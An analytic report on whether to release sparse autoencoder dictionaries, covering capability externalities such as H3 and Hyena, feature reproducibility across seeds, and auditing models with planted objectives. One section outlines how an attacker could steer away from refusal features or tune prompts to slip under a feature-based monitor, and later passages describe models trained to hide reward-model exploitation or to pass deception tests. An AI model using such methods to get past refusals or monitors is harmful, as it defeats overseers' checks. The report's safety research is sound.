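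Small error rates add up when an explanation uses several labels. If an explanation uses ten labels and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Errors in a shared dictionary can affect every paper that uses it. Suppose any one dictionary has a 20% chance of missing a certain concept. If five groups each train their own and the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000. If all five download the same dictionary, the chance is 1 in 5. The true difference is smaller because separately trained dictionaries can also share faults when groups use similar methods, as they do in practice.

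Supporters of release can reply that a shared fault is easier to find and needs fixing only once. This is right if people look for faults and if corrections reach the papers that used the old file. Either way, distortion is a poor argument for secrecy. Anyone who accepts that sharing can distort research should want several dictionaries for each model from different groups, clear test results for the labels, and tools for the models that nobody has covered.

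### Hobbhahn and Chan's criterion for publishing

The second worry, which predates most of the large releases, is about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether findings could advance capabilities faster than alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They accept that publishing has large benefits, including getting feedback, attracting new recruits and letting others build on the work. They consider publishing good as long as it doesn't advance capabilities more than alignment.

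One way to make this precise is to measure both in time. Let T_A be the time until researchers know how to align very powerful AI, and T_C the time until someone builds it. The safety margin is T_C − T_A. If publishing an artifact shortens T_A by a and T_C by c, the new margin is

(T_C − c) − (T_A − a) = (T_C − T_A) + (a − c)

so publishing helps when a is greater than c. An artifact that saves alignment researchers four months and brings powerful AI one month closer adds three months to the margin.

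Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability could increase capabilities. A finding might directly make a model better, although they knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. A finding might also inspire someone else's design. Third, a tool might speed up ordinary development, because a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept may need fewer training runs to teach it. Dictionaries are mainly tools of this third kind, and the Qwen team already uses features in training.

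The two researchers advise the most caution with fundamental insights into how networks work, which could lead to new architectures or training methods. They see less risk in detection techniques such as probes, and very little in further examples of a known result. A dictionary is harder to place because people can use it both for detection, like a probe, and to look for fundamental insights.

They also think better tools probably help capabilities in proportion to how much they help alignment. If a tool helps alignment by a and capabilities by c = ra, where r is fixed, publishing it changes the margin by (1 − r)a. A better tool makes this change larger, but publishing increases the margin only if r is below 1.

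One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post, argues that r is above 1 because alignment is harder than improving capabilities and fewer people work on it. Another replies that this doesn't follow, because developers who already have many ways to improve a model may gain little from one more, while a single workable idea could help alignment researchers a lot if they have none. The reply is logically sound, but nobody has measured r.

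A good record so far doesn't show that publishing is beneficial overall either, since Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to have most of the impact. If 99 publications each add 0.1 months to the margin and the hundredth removes 20, the total is 9.9 − 20 = −10.1 months, even though 99% of the publications helped. Hobbhahn and Chan also point out that the benefits could be just as uneven. This is a stronger reason to scrutinize the rare major finding than to hold back routine ones.

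The post includes other researchers' opinions, which disagree. Stephen Casper notes that making a model more interpretable often makes it less capable, and suggests that work too risky to publish may often not be worth doing. Neel Nanda thinks a large and open field matters more than most indirect effects on capabilities, though he would still ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher. Lucius Bushnaq believes interpretability has done little for capabilities because it is still very bad. He thinks alignment requires enough understanding to write a model about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such understanding could also lead to massive capability gains.

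### Soares's case for a trusted circle

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar argument about timing in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thought that it needed to grow and that secrecy would hinder this. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would produce serious capability gains first. Researchers would therefore have to start working in private before they succeeded.

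Soares proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. He acknowledged the drawbacks. He also thought keeping direct capabilities research private mattered far more than keeping interpretability research private.

Soares's conclusion follows if the capability gains come first. But it is hard to know when to stop publishing, and he didn't offer a test for this. A group that stops early may never reach a breakthrough, but by the time a breakthrough is obvious, the group may already have published the steps leading to it.

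A commenter on his post objects that people underestimate the harm done by secrecy because they picture interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it is also about building tools, the commenter argues, it needs many users who complain, fix small faults and add features, as users of open-source machine learning libraries have done. This objection applies especially to artifacts. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for good tools that let everyone look inside their models.

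This objection is persuasive for software libraries, which improve as people edit them. It is weaker for a finished dictionary, because users can report a bad label but usually can't repair the dictionary without retraining it.

### The H3 and Hyena case

Research on state space models gives this debate a real example. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention to compare each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. State space models instead carry forward a summary of fixed size. They need less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they predicted language less well than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

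They used two small tasks. In the induction head task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a" again, and must output "2". They chose these tasks because of interpretability research by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, who had argued that the ability to solve such tasks explains most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

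Attention solved both puzzles perfectly. Two existing state space designs scored 36% and 7% on the first, and 86% and 78% on the second. Fu and colleagues then designed a new layer, H3, to supply what was missing:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are learned transformations of the input, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and each SSM is a kind of memory. SSM_shift stores the last few tokens. When the model processes "2", SSM_shift still holds "a", so the multiplication passes the 2 to SSM_diag, which stores it. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the 2. H3 scored 100% and 99.8%.

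The improvement carried over to real text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. For models of about 125 million parameters, the older designs had perplexities of 24.9 and 24.0, compared with 21.0 for H3 and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 for the rest reached 19.6.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended the design, guided by more puzzles of this kind. Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens, in models with a few hundred million parameters. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its central operation ran 100 times faster than well-optimised attention.

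Hobbhahn and Chan reported that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation for two capabilities papers, as the papers' authors had confirmed. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which discusses H3 and Hyena, called them a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, but said designs of this type were unlikely to become the state of the art. In a reply to the post, Chan wrote that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. He added that this was weak evidence about the future, since few advances of any kind last and a single one could have a very large effect.

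Developments since then have weakened his reply. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) combined H3's design with part of the Transformer to build a widely used design, and they used the induction head task to motivate a key change. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that consist largely of layers of a later version, Mamba-2, with only a few attention layers. The largest has 550 billion parameters (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Hyena's developers scaled a descendant of it to 40 billion parameters for the Evo 2 models of DNA (*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, 2025). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a recent Alibaba design that uses a looser relative of H3 in three of every four layers.

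So designs in this line have lasted at large scale, but it is much less clear how much interpretability contributed. In Fu and colleagues' tests, an older state space design with two attention layers added reached a perplexity of 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid's 19.6. The attention layers can presumably do the recall themselves, so the fix that interpretability inspired seems to matter less in hybrids such as the Nemotron and Alibaba models. Gu and Dao also made large changes, and others might have reached the same designs by trial and error.

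In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) gives interpretability more credit. Potts lists H3 among several cases in which interpretability improved models, and rejects the view that such gains must disappear with scale. For example, researchers who studied how Transformers keep track of word order found methods that helped make very long inputs possible. Potts also thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. Together, these judgments suggest that c was larger than a up to 2025. However, Potts doesn't argue for secrecy and wants the field to produce more model improvements.

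The H3 case supports Soares's concern about insights more than it supports withholding SAEs, because Fu and colleagues drew on a published idea and didn't need a dictionary. A rule against releasing feature maps would not have prevented H3, though a rule against publishing fundamental findings might have delayed it.

### A labelled map for attackers

Chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests, and a dictionary may contain features that are active when they refuse. An attacker with an open-weight model could search the dictionary's labels for "refusal" and steer the model away from the feature they find. If that feature helps cause refusals, the model may answer requests it would otherwise decline. The attacker could also strengthen a feature linked to harmful content. Neither change requires training, and the attacker can use the labels to choose which features to try first.

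A shared dictionary could also help people avoid detection. Suppose a company flags a conversation whenever a certain feature's score exceeds a threshold. An attacker with the same model and dictionary could privately test many wordings of a request and send one that scores below the threshold. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that knowledge of safety features could help attackers get past monitors. They recommend responsible disclosure but don't regard dual use as a reason to restrict research. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey, lists the removal of safety mechanisms as a risk and also calls for disclosure norms.

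If everyone has the same tools for detecting deception, even well-meaning companies may train their models until the tools no longer detect any. The models might then pass the tests while remaining deceptive in ways the tests don't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan call this "leaking the alignment test set". Keeping some tests in reserve would help, although they thought this risk much less important than the risk of faster capabilities.

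The misuse argument is strongest where attackers lack skill or time, because a label saves them a search. But the harm from a release is only what it adds to the attacker's other options. If an attacker can already break a model's safeguards in 90% of attempts, the release can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, though it might still make attacks take less effort.

The same map also helps defenders, who can use it to build monitors and find weak safeguards. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, a forum post that draws on debates in biosecurity, argues that interpretability tools favour defenders when people use them correctly, though not in every case. With open-weight models, however, defenders can improve the next version but can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

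### Options between full release and secrecy

A laboratory could publish its findings and release the dictionary some months later. This would give it time to test the labels and give safety researchers with early access a head start. A delay is less effective against misuse. A software company can use the time to fix a flaw before announcing it, but a laboratory can't fix the copies of an open-weight model that are already on other people's computers. Delay also reduces the artifact's value, because newer models soon appear. Five months after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3, Neuronpedia was already listing dictionaries for Gemma 4.

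Another option is to share only with a vetted group. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing work that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing low-risk work widely. They also describe intermediate steps with growing audiences, from a specialist forum to a public preprint to a conference. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) compares selective sharing to keeping smallpox samples in a few secure laboratories, but calls the analogy imperfect. One difference is that anyone in the group can copy a file in seconds.

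AI companies already limit access to some models. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples. These companies can keep the model on their own servers and cut off a customer who misuses it. A laboratory could do the same with a dictionary by letting people query it online without downloading it. In both cases someone has to decide who gets access, and students and independent researchers are most likely to be left out.

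A laboratory can also remove selected features, as Goodfire did before releasing its Llama dictionary. It can do this by deleting each feature's row from the encoder and column from the decoder. However, a removed feature may still be recoverable from the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original activation and the dictionary's reconstruction of it. Suppose a toy dictionary has only two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the laboratory deletes the second. The activation (3, 1) is then reconstructed as (3, 0), and the error is (0, 1), the missing direction. Recovering a feature from a real model would be harder because the error contains much else, but an attacker could look for the missing direction by comparing the errors on prompts that the model refuses with those on prompts that it answers.

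Finally, a licence can forbid harmful uses, or the use of an artifact to improve capabilities. A large company may comply because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, though outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had used a dictionary in private training. An anonymous attacker has little reason to comply. Licences therefore address concerns about capabilities better than concerns about misuse.

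None of these restrictions does much about distortion, and some would make it worse by leaving fewer people to check each dictionary.

### The factual questions in dispute

The case for release and the three cases for caution depend on the answers to these questions:

- **Reliability.** Do dictionaries trained separately on the same model find the same features, and do their labels hold up on new text? If not, shared results are less trustworthy and the distortion argument is stronger.
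- **Usefulness for safety.** Have outsiders used open dictionaries to find or fix safety problems that cheaper methods miss? The case for release needs this, and so does any claim that a is large.
- **Research choices.** Do free artifacts change which models and methods people study, and are the projects they give up more valuable?
- **Capabilities.** How much do artifacts speed up the development of more capable models, compared with how much they speed up alignment?
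- **Probes and activation data.** What can researchers do with these that they can't do with a dictionary, and what private or dangerous information do they reveal?
- **Help to attackers.** How much does a labelled feature map add to the methods that already work on open-weight models?
- **Cost and control.** Would outsiders train their own versions if a laboratory withheld an artifact, and do restrictions actually keep it from the people they are meant to stop?

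## Whether shared dictionaries can be reproduced and trusted

Reproducing a dictionary can mean running the published file and getting the same feature scores, training the dictionary again, or finding the same features in a second training run. Outsiders can nearly always run the file, but they can only partly repeat the training of the largest suites, and a second training run finds only some of the same features. Even a perfectly repeatable dictionary might describe the training text better than it describes the model, so researchers need to test for that separately.

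### Running the file and repeating the training

Two people who run the same dictionary weights and model on the same text get the same feature scores, apart from small rounding differences. A reader can therefore check a claim about a feature if the paper names the exact dictionary file.

Repeating the training also takes the recipe, the training text and a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind published much of the recipe for Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall et al.), including the learning rate (0.00007), the batch size (4,096), the starting values of the weights and thresholds, and the schedule that phases in the sparsity penalty over the first 50,000 steps. But the training text for the main dictionaries, like that for *Qwen-Scope*, came from the developer's own pretraining mix. Outsiders don't have this text, so they have to substitute public text to repeat the training of either suite.

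The dictionaries for Gemma's chat models are easier to reproduce because their starting dictionaries and training prompts (from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M) are public. Anyone can run Gemma to generate new replies, though the wording would differ from the originals.

If a dictionary trained on substitute text has different features from the original, the cause could be the text or the random starting point of the training run. To separate the two, researchers need to know how much dictionaries trained on identical text differ.

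### How to compute the overlap between two dictionaries

Because two training runs number their features differently, researchers compare the features' directions, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions, each a list of 4,096 numbers, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size (1/√4,096), so a high value almost never arises by chance.

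Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the features of two dictionaries one-to-one. They use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

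For example, the toy dictionary from earlier has the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71). Suppose a second run learns g₁ = (0.6, 0.8), g₂ = (1, 0) and g₃ = (−0.8, 0.6). The cosines are:

| | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| d₂ | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| d₃ | 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.14 |

The best pairing is d₁ with g₂, d₂ with g₃ and d₃ with g₁, which gives a total of 2.59. Two of the three pairs reach 0.7, so the overlap is 67%. A looser rule lets several features share a partner. Under that rule d₂ also has a match, because its cosine with g₁ is 0.8, and the overlap rises to 100%.

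The choice of rule matters much less in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched features. The threshold deserves more attention, because with a cosine threshold of 0.7, two "shared" features can point in directions up to about 46 degrees apart.

### Same model, same text, different seed

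Paulo and Belrose trained two top-k SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160m, a small open model from EleutherAI. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens of public text in the same order and differed only in their random seed. The resulting dictionaries had about 32,000 features each and shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduces the share of features that have no counterpart. When the two researchers compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automatic test. It was paired with an unrelated feature in another dictionary,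 for short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had downloaded only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

Earlier results were more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, an older type that zeroes only negative scores and penalises the total size of the rest. This type was also more stable in their tests. Overlap fell when they made dictionaries wider or allowed more active features, and rose when they trained for longer.

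Gerasimov and colleagues ran a much larger seed study. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with 16,384 features each. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. The average was about 75%. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared types of SAE:

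| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

In this table, the dictionary types that reconstruct activations better are less stable. Qwen-Scope uses top-k and Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, so both suites probably contain a minority of features that would rarely reappear in a second training run. The table can't give exact shares for those suites, because its results come from GPT-2, which is much smaller than the models they cover.

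The 75% average isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% either, because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, took activations from the residual stream instead of an MLP, and compared only decoder directions.

The amount of training text also matters, and reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether it was enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Most of the smaller runs reconstructed activations almost as well as the large one. But for a variant of top-k, only 2% of the features trained on 5 million tokens matched those from the large run, rising to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

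These figures may even overstate the overlap between dictionaries trained from different random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen unless the runs had started from the same weights.

Training on more text doesn't completely remove the instability. In the GPT-2 study, the share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

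### Why there is no final list of features

Even a perfectly stable training method would not determine how many features to learn. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature can be divided into smaller ones. If SAEs found such a set, training a large enough dictionary would determine what a model's concepts are.

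Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by inserting features from a larger dictionary into it. The experiments used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from the first Gemma Scope. Some inserted features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same content and the combined reconstruction included it twice.

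Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE often broke features into recognisable parts. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The pressure towards few active features can produce such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with a separate feature for each colour and each shape needs six features, and a blue square activates two of them, which adds 2λ to the training loss. A dictionary with one feature for each combination needs nine, but a blue square activates only one, which adds λ. If both reconstruct the activation perfectly, training favours the nine combinations, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. In general, m colours and n shapes need m + n separate features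 or m × n combined ones, so a wider dictionary has room for more combinations.

The four SAE widths in Gemma Scope 2, from 16,000 to a million features, therefore do not get progressively closer to one correct list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible, but it lets researchers choose a width after seeing the results. If a team tries four widths and reports only the one with a clear deception feature, its evidence is weaker than it appears.

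### When different features cover the same ground

One reply to the seed studies is that two dictionaries can describe the same part of a model's activity using different directions. For example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between directions from different sets is 0.67, so no directions match under the usual threshold.

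Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in their GPT-2 dictionaries. The unstable features were concentrated in a smaller region of activation space than the stable ones, and the region found in one run also fitted the unstable features of other runs. They then made artificial data with 80 concepts that each had their own direction and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

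The unstable features also had less effect on the model. Removing stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the researchers chose because unstable features are active less often. Also, 39% of the labels for unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones. Many unstable features seem to respond to fragments of spelling or punctuation.

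This argument gives good support to dictionaries as descriptions of a whole layer, but weaker support to claims about single features. If a paper labels one feature and steers with it, its conclusions depend on that feature being more than an arbitrary axis. A feature's average effect on predictions is also a poor guide to its importance for safety. A feature for hiding information from users might be active in one conversation in a million, so removing it would barely change the average even if the behaviour depended on it. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their evidence doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

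The researchers also made a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the features most likely to reappear, and training the result briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. A laboratory could release a dictionary made this way, but it would have to pay for several training runs.

A feature can recur across runs and still have the wrong label, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

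### Features that miss their own concept

Labels come from passages on which a feature is active, so they reveal little about similar passages on which it is inactive. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may be active only on harmful requests and still miss many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for such gaps. They collected 15 passages on which a feature was active and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. They gave it no label, so a badly worded label couldn't affect the result. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active.

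In a test of a million-feature dictionary from the first Gemma Scope, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But among the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic labelling test, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

Tian and colleagues tested whether bad imitations by the language model had caused these misses. They asked human judges to rate 62 new passages on which a feature had been inactive, without telling them where the passages came from. The judges found 79% of these indistinguishable from the original passages, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so the misses seem to be real.

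Only 6% of the well-labelled features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, which is encouraging for people who use public labels. But the researchers had already excluded all but 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features, because the rest were active too rarely or depended on long passages. The excluded features may well include many that matter for safety, because dangerous behaviour is rare in ordinary text.

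Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries became wider, and Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less. Both findings are reasons for caution with the widest public files. Their features are often more specific, but each one is less likely to reappear in another run and more likely to miss examples of its concept. A monitor that relied on a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss about half of the cases it should catch.

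### Random models and random directions

If feature labels describe what a model has learned, they should work less well on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on both versions. A language model then labelled a sample of the features and tested the labels. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was clearer for the smallest models and narrowed for larger ones, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

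The likely explanation is that text has structure before any model processes it. A random network still turns each occurrence of a rare word into similar numbers, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. The feature's label may be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the model learned. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues destroyed this structure by giving every token new random numbers each time it appeared. The scores fell to about chance.

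The trained and random models did differ in other ways. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent abstract concepts. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a random GPT-2, they found far fewer stable features than in the trained model, which had a large set of them across a wide range of thresholds.

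So dictionaries do capture something that a model gains from training, but label scores are a bad way to detect it. McDougall and colleagues used a labelling test of this general kind to evaluate Gemma Scope 2. A good score on that test shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but the feature may not reflect anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, but trained SAEs on its layer 12 with either the encoder or decoder directions fixed at random values. In a milder version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows results for a variant of top-k. The concept test measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as a profession or a language; guessing scores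 0.5. The editing test measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

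Labels for the near-random dictionary scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They say this is a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

The paper's claim that the random versions "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. In its significance tests across several models and layers, the fully trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did better on the concept test in 21 and on the editing test in 20.

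The near-random dictionary is also less random than it sounds. Suppose r is a feature's random starting direction and f is the direction of a real concept, at right angles to r. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

meets the constraint, because its cosine with r is 0.8. But its cosine with f is 0.6, when a random direction in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore move the feature a long way towards a real concept. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with f. With that limit, the variance explained fell to 0.69, the concept score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

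The label scores were high because the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, could still learn freely in both versions with restricted decoders. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the encoder fixed instead, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. This suggests that trained encoders learn something useful, even if the standard tests don't show it well.

The paper's experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues created activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some common and others rare, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but Top-k recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered 7% to 9%. The SAEs found mainly the most common features, which account for most of the variance.

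Recovering features from real models may be easier or harder than from this artificial one, since nobody knows how many features real models have or how those features are arranged. The result also depends heavily on the setup, because top-k recovered 99.9% of the artificial features when all of them were equally common. Even so, a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the rare features a safety researcher might be looking for.

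Removing a feature and seeing what changes is a more direct test of whether it reflects the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose directions favour a coherent group of output tokens, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "ice". They removed such features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models ran. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and test, this changed the score of the feature's main token more than removing a control feature of matched size did.

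This is good evidence that some features have the effects we would predict from their directions. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because adding or removing a direction that points towards a token will usually change that token's score. Only about a quarter of the Gemma 2 features met the coherence criteria, and that share depends on cutoffs Liu and Deng chose. The other features may do something less visible, such as directing attention, but this experiment doesn't show that their labels are right.

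### What a shared file hides and what extra seeds reveal

When everyone downloads the same file, nobody sees the differences between training runs. Suppose a group finds a flattery feature in a public dictionary. Before anyone checks, it is equally likely to be a stable feature, which reappears in 95% of runs, or an unstable one, which reappears in 5%. If a second group trains its own dictionary and finds a match, the probability that the feature is stable rises to

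(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

If the second group downloads the original file instead, it will find the feature in either case, so the probability stays at 50%. Ten more groups using the same file would not change the probability, because they would all be relying on the same training run.

A shared seed can also produce misleading results. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Other researchers had reported good results from matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depended on the common seed. Two dictionaries that start from the same numbers may learn similar directions partly because of that shared start, and not only because the layers represent the same concepts.

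Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and sparsity in each of its richer sets, so users can test a feature's stability without training anything. They can compute the cosine similarity between a feature in that configuration and every feature in the other runs. If a feature in another run reaches 0.7, they can check whether it is active on the same passages and has the same steering effect. If none does, they can test whether a few features together reproduce the direction, which might happen if the runs learned different axes for the same region.

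Users can't apply this check directly to dictionaries of other widths or at other layers. A few extra seeds also give only a rough estimate of how often a feature reappears. With one extra seed, the rate can only be 0% or 100%, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues made 95 comparisons. Training for the tools that span several layers starts from finished single-layer dictionaries, so two runs may agree partly because they started from similar features. And if a concept was rare in the training text, every seed may miss it. Still, the check is more than Qwen-Scope provides, since its file list includes no repeat runs.

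McDougall and colleagues don't report how well the seeds agree in their evaluation. Publishing that figure would be an easy first step, but a major suite still needs to be replicated independently. An outside group could train new dictionaries for Gemma 3 at one of the four layers that have extra seeds, using Google DeepMind's published settings, public text and its own seeds. The agreement between the official seeds would serve as a baseline. If the official dictionaries shared 60% of their features with each other and 55% with the outside dictionaries, the private text would seem to matter little. If they shared only 20% with the outside dictionaries, many of the published features would probably depend on that text.

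The group could then check which published findings about particular Gemma Scope 2 features still hold in the new dictionaries. Training these dictionaries should be affordable for a small model. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their 73,728-feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours on a single GPU. They used far less text than Google DeepMind did for the first Gemma Scope, so a faithful repeat would take longer, but one layer would still need only a tiny fraction of the compute for a full suite.

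## What open dictionaries have been used for

A dictionary can be useful even if a second training run would reproduce only some of its features. A safety researcher may need just one feature that points to a real fault, and can then confirm the fault by other means. Dictionaries are useful to the extent that people who have them find or fix problems that people without them miss.

McDougall and colleagues credited the first Gemma Scope suite, when they announced Gemma Scope 2, with enabling research on hallucination, on identifying a model's secret knowledge and on training safer models. The announcement gives no results from this research, so it doesn't show how much the dictionaries contributed. Auditing experiments are easier to judge because the researchers plant a fault in a model and can check whether an investigator has found it.

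### Looking for a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model it had trained to exploit faults in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for auditing tools, reports that three teams found the hidden objective. The model was a version of Claude, and Anthropic had trained the model's dictionary partly on the documents used to plant the objective. The model and dictionary were both internal, so the exercise provides little evidence about public suites of dictionaries.

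Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the auditing game experiment from openly available parts. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on Anthropic's documents, which describe 52 supposed faults of reward models, and then taught it to exploit the faults and hide that it was doing so. Two questioning tricks that had sometimes exposed the original model almost never worked on the new one.

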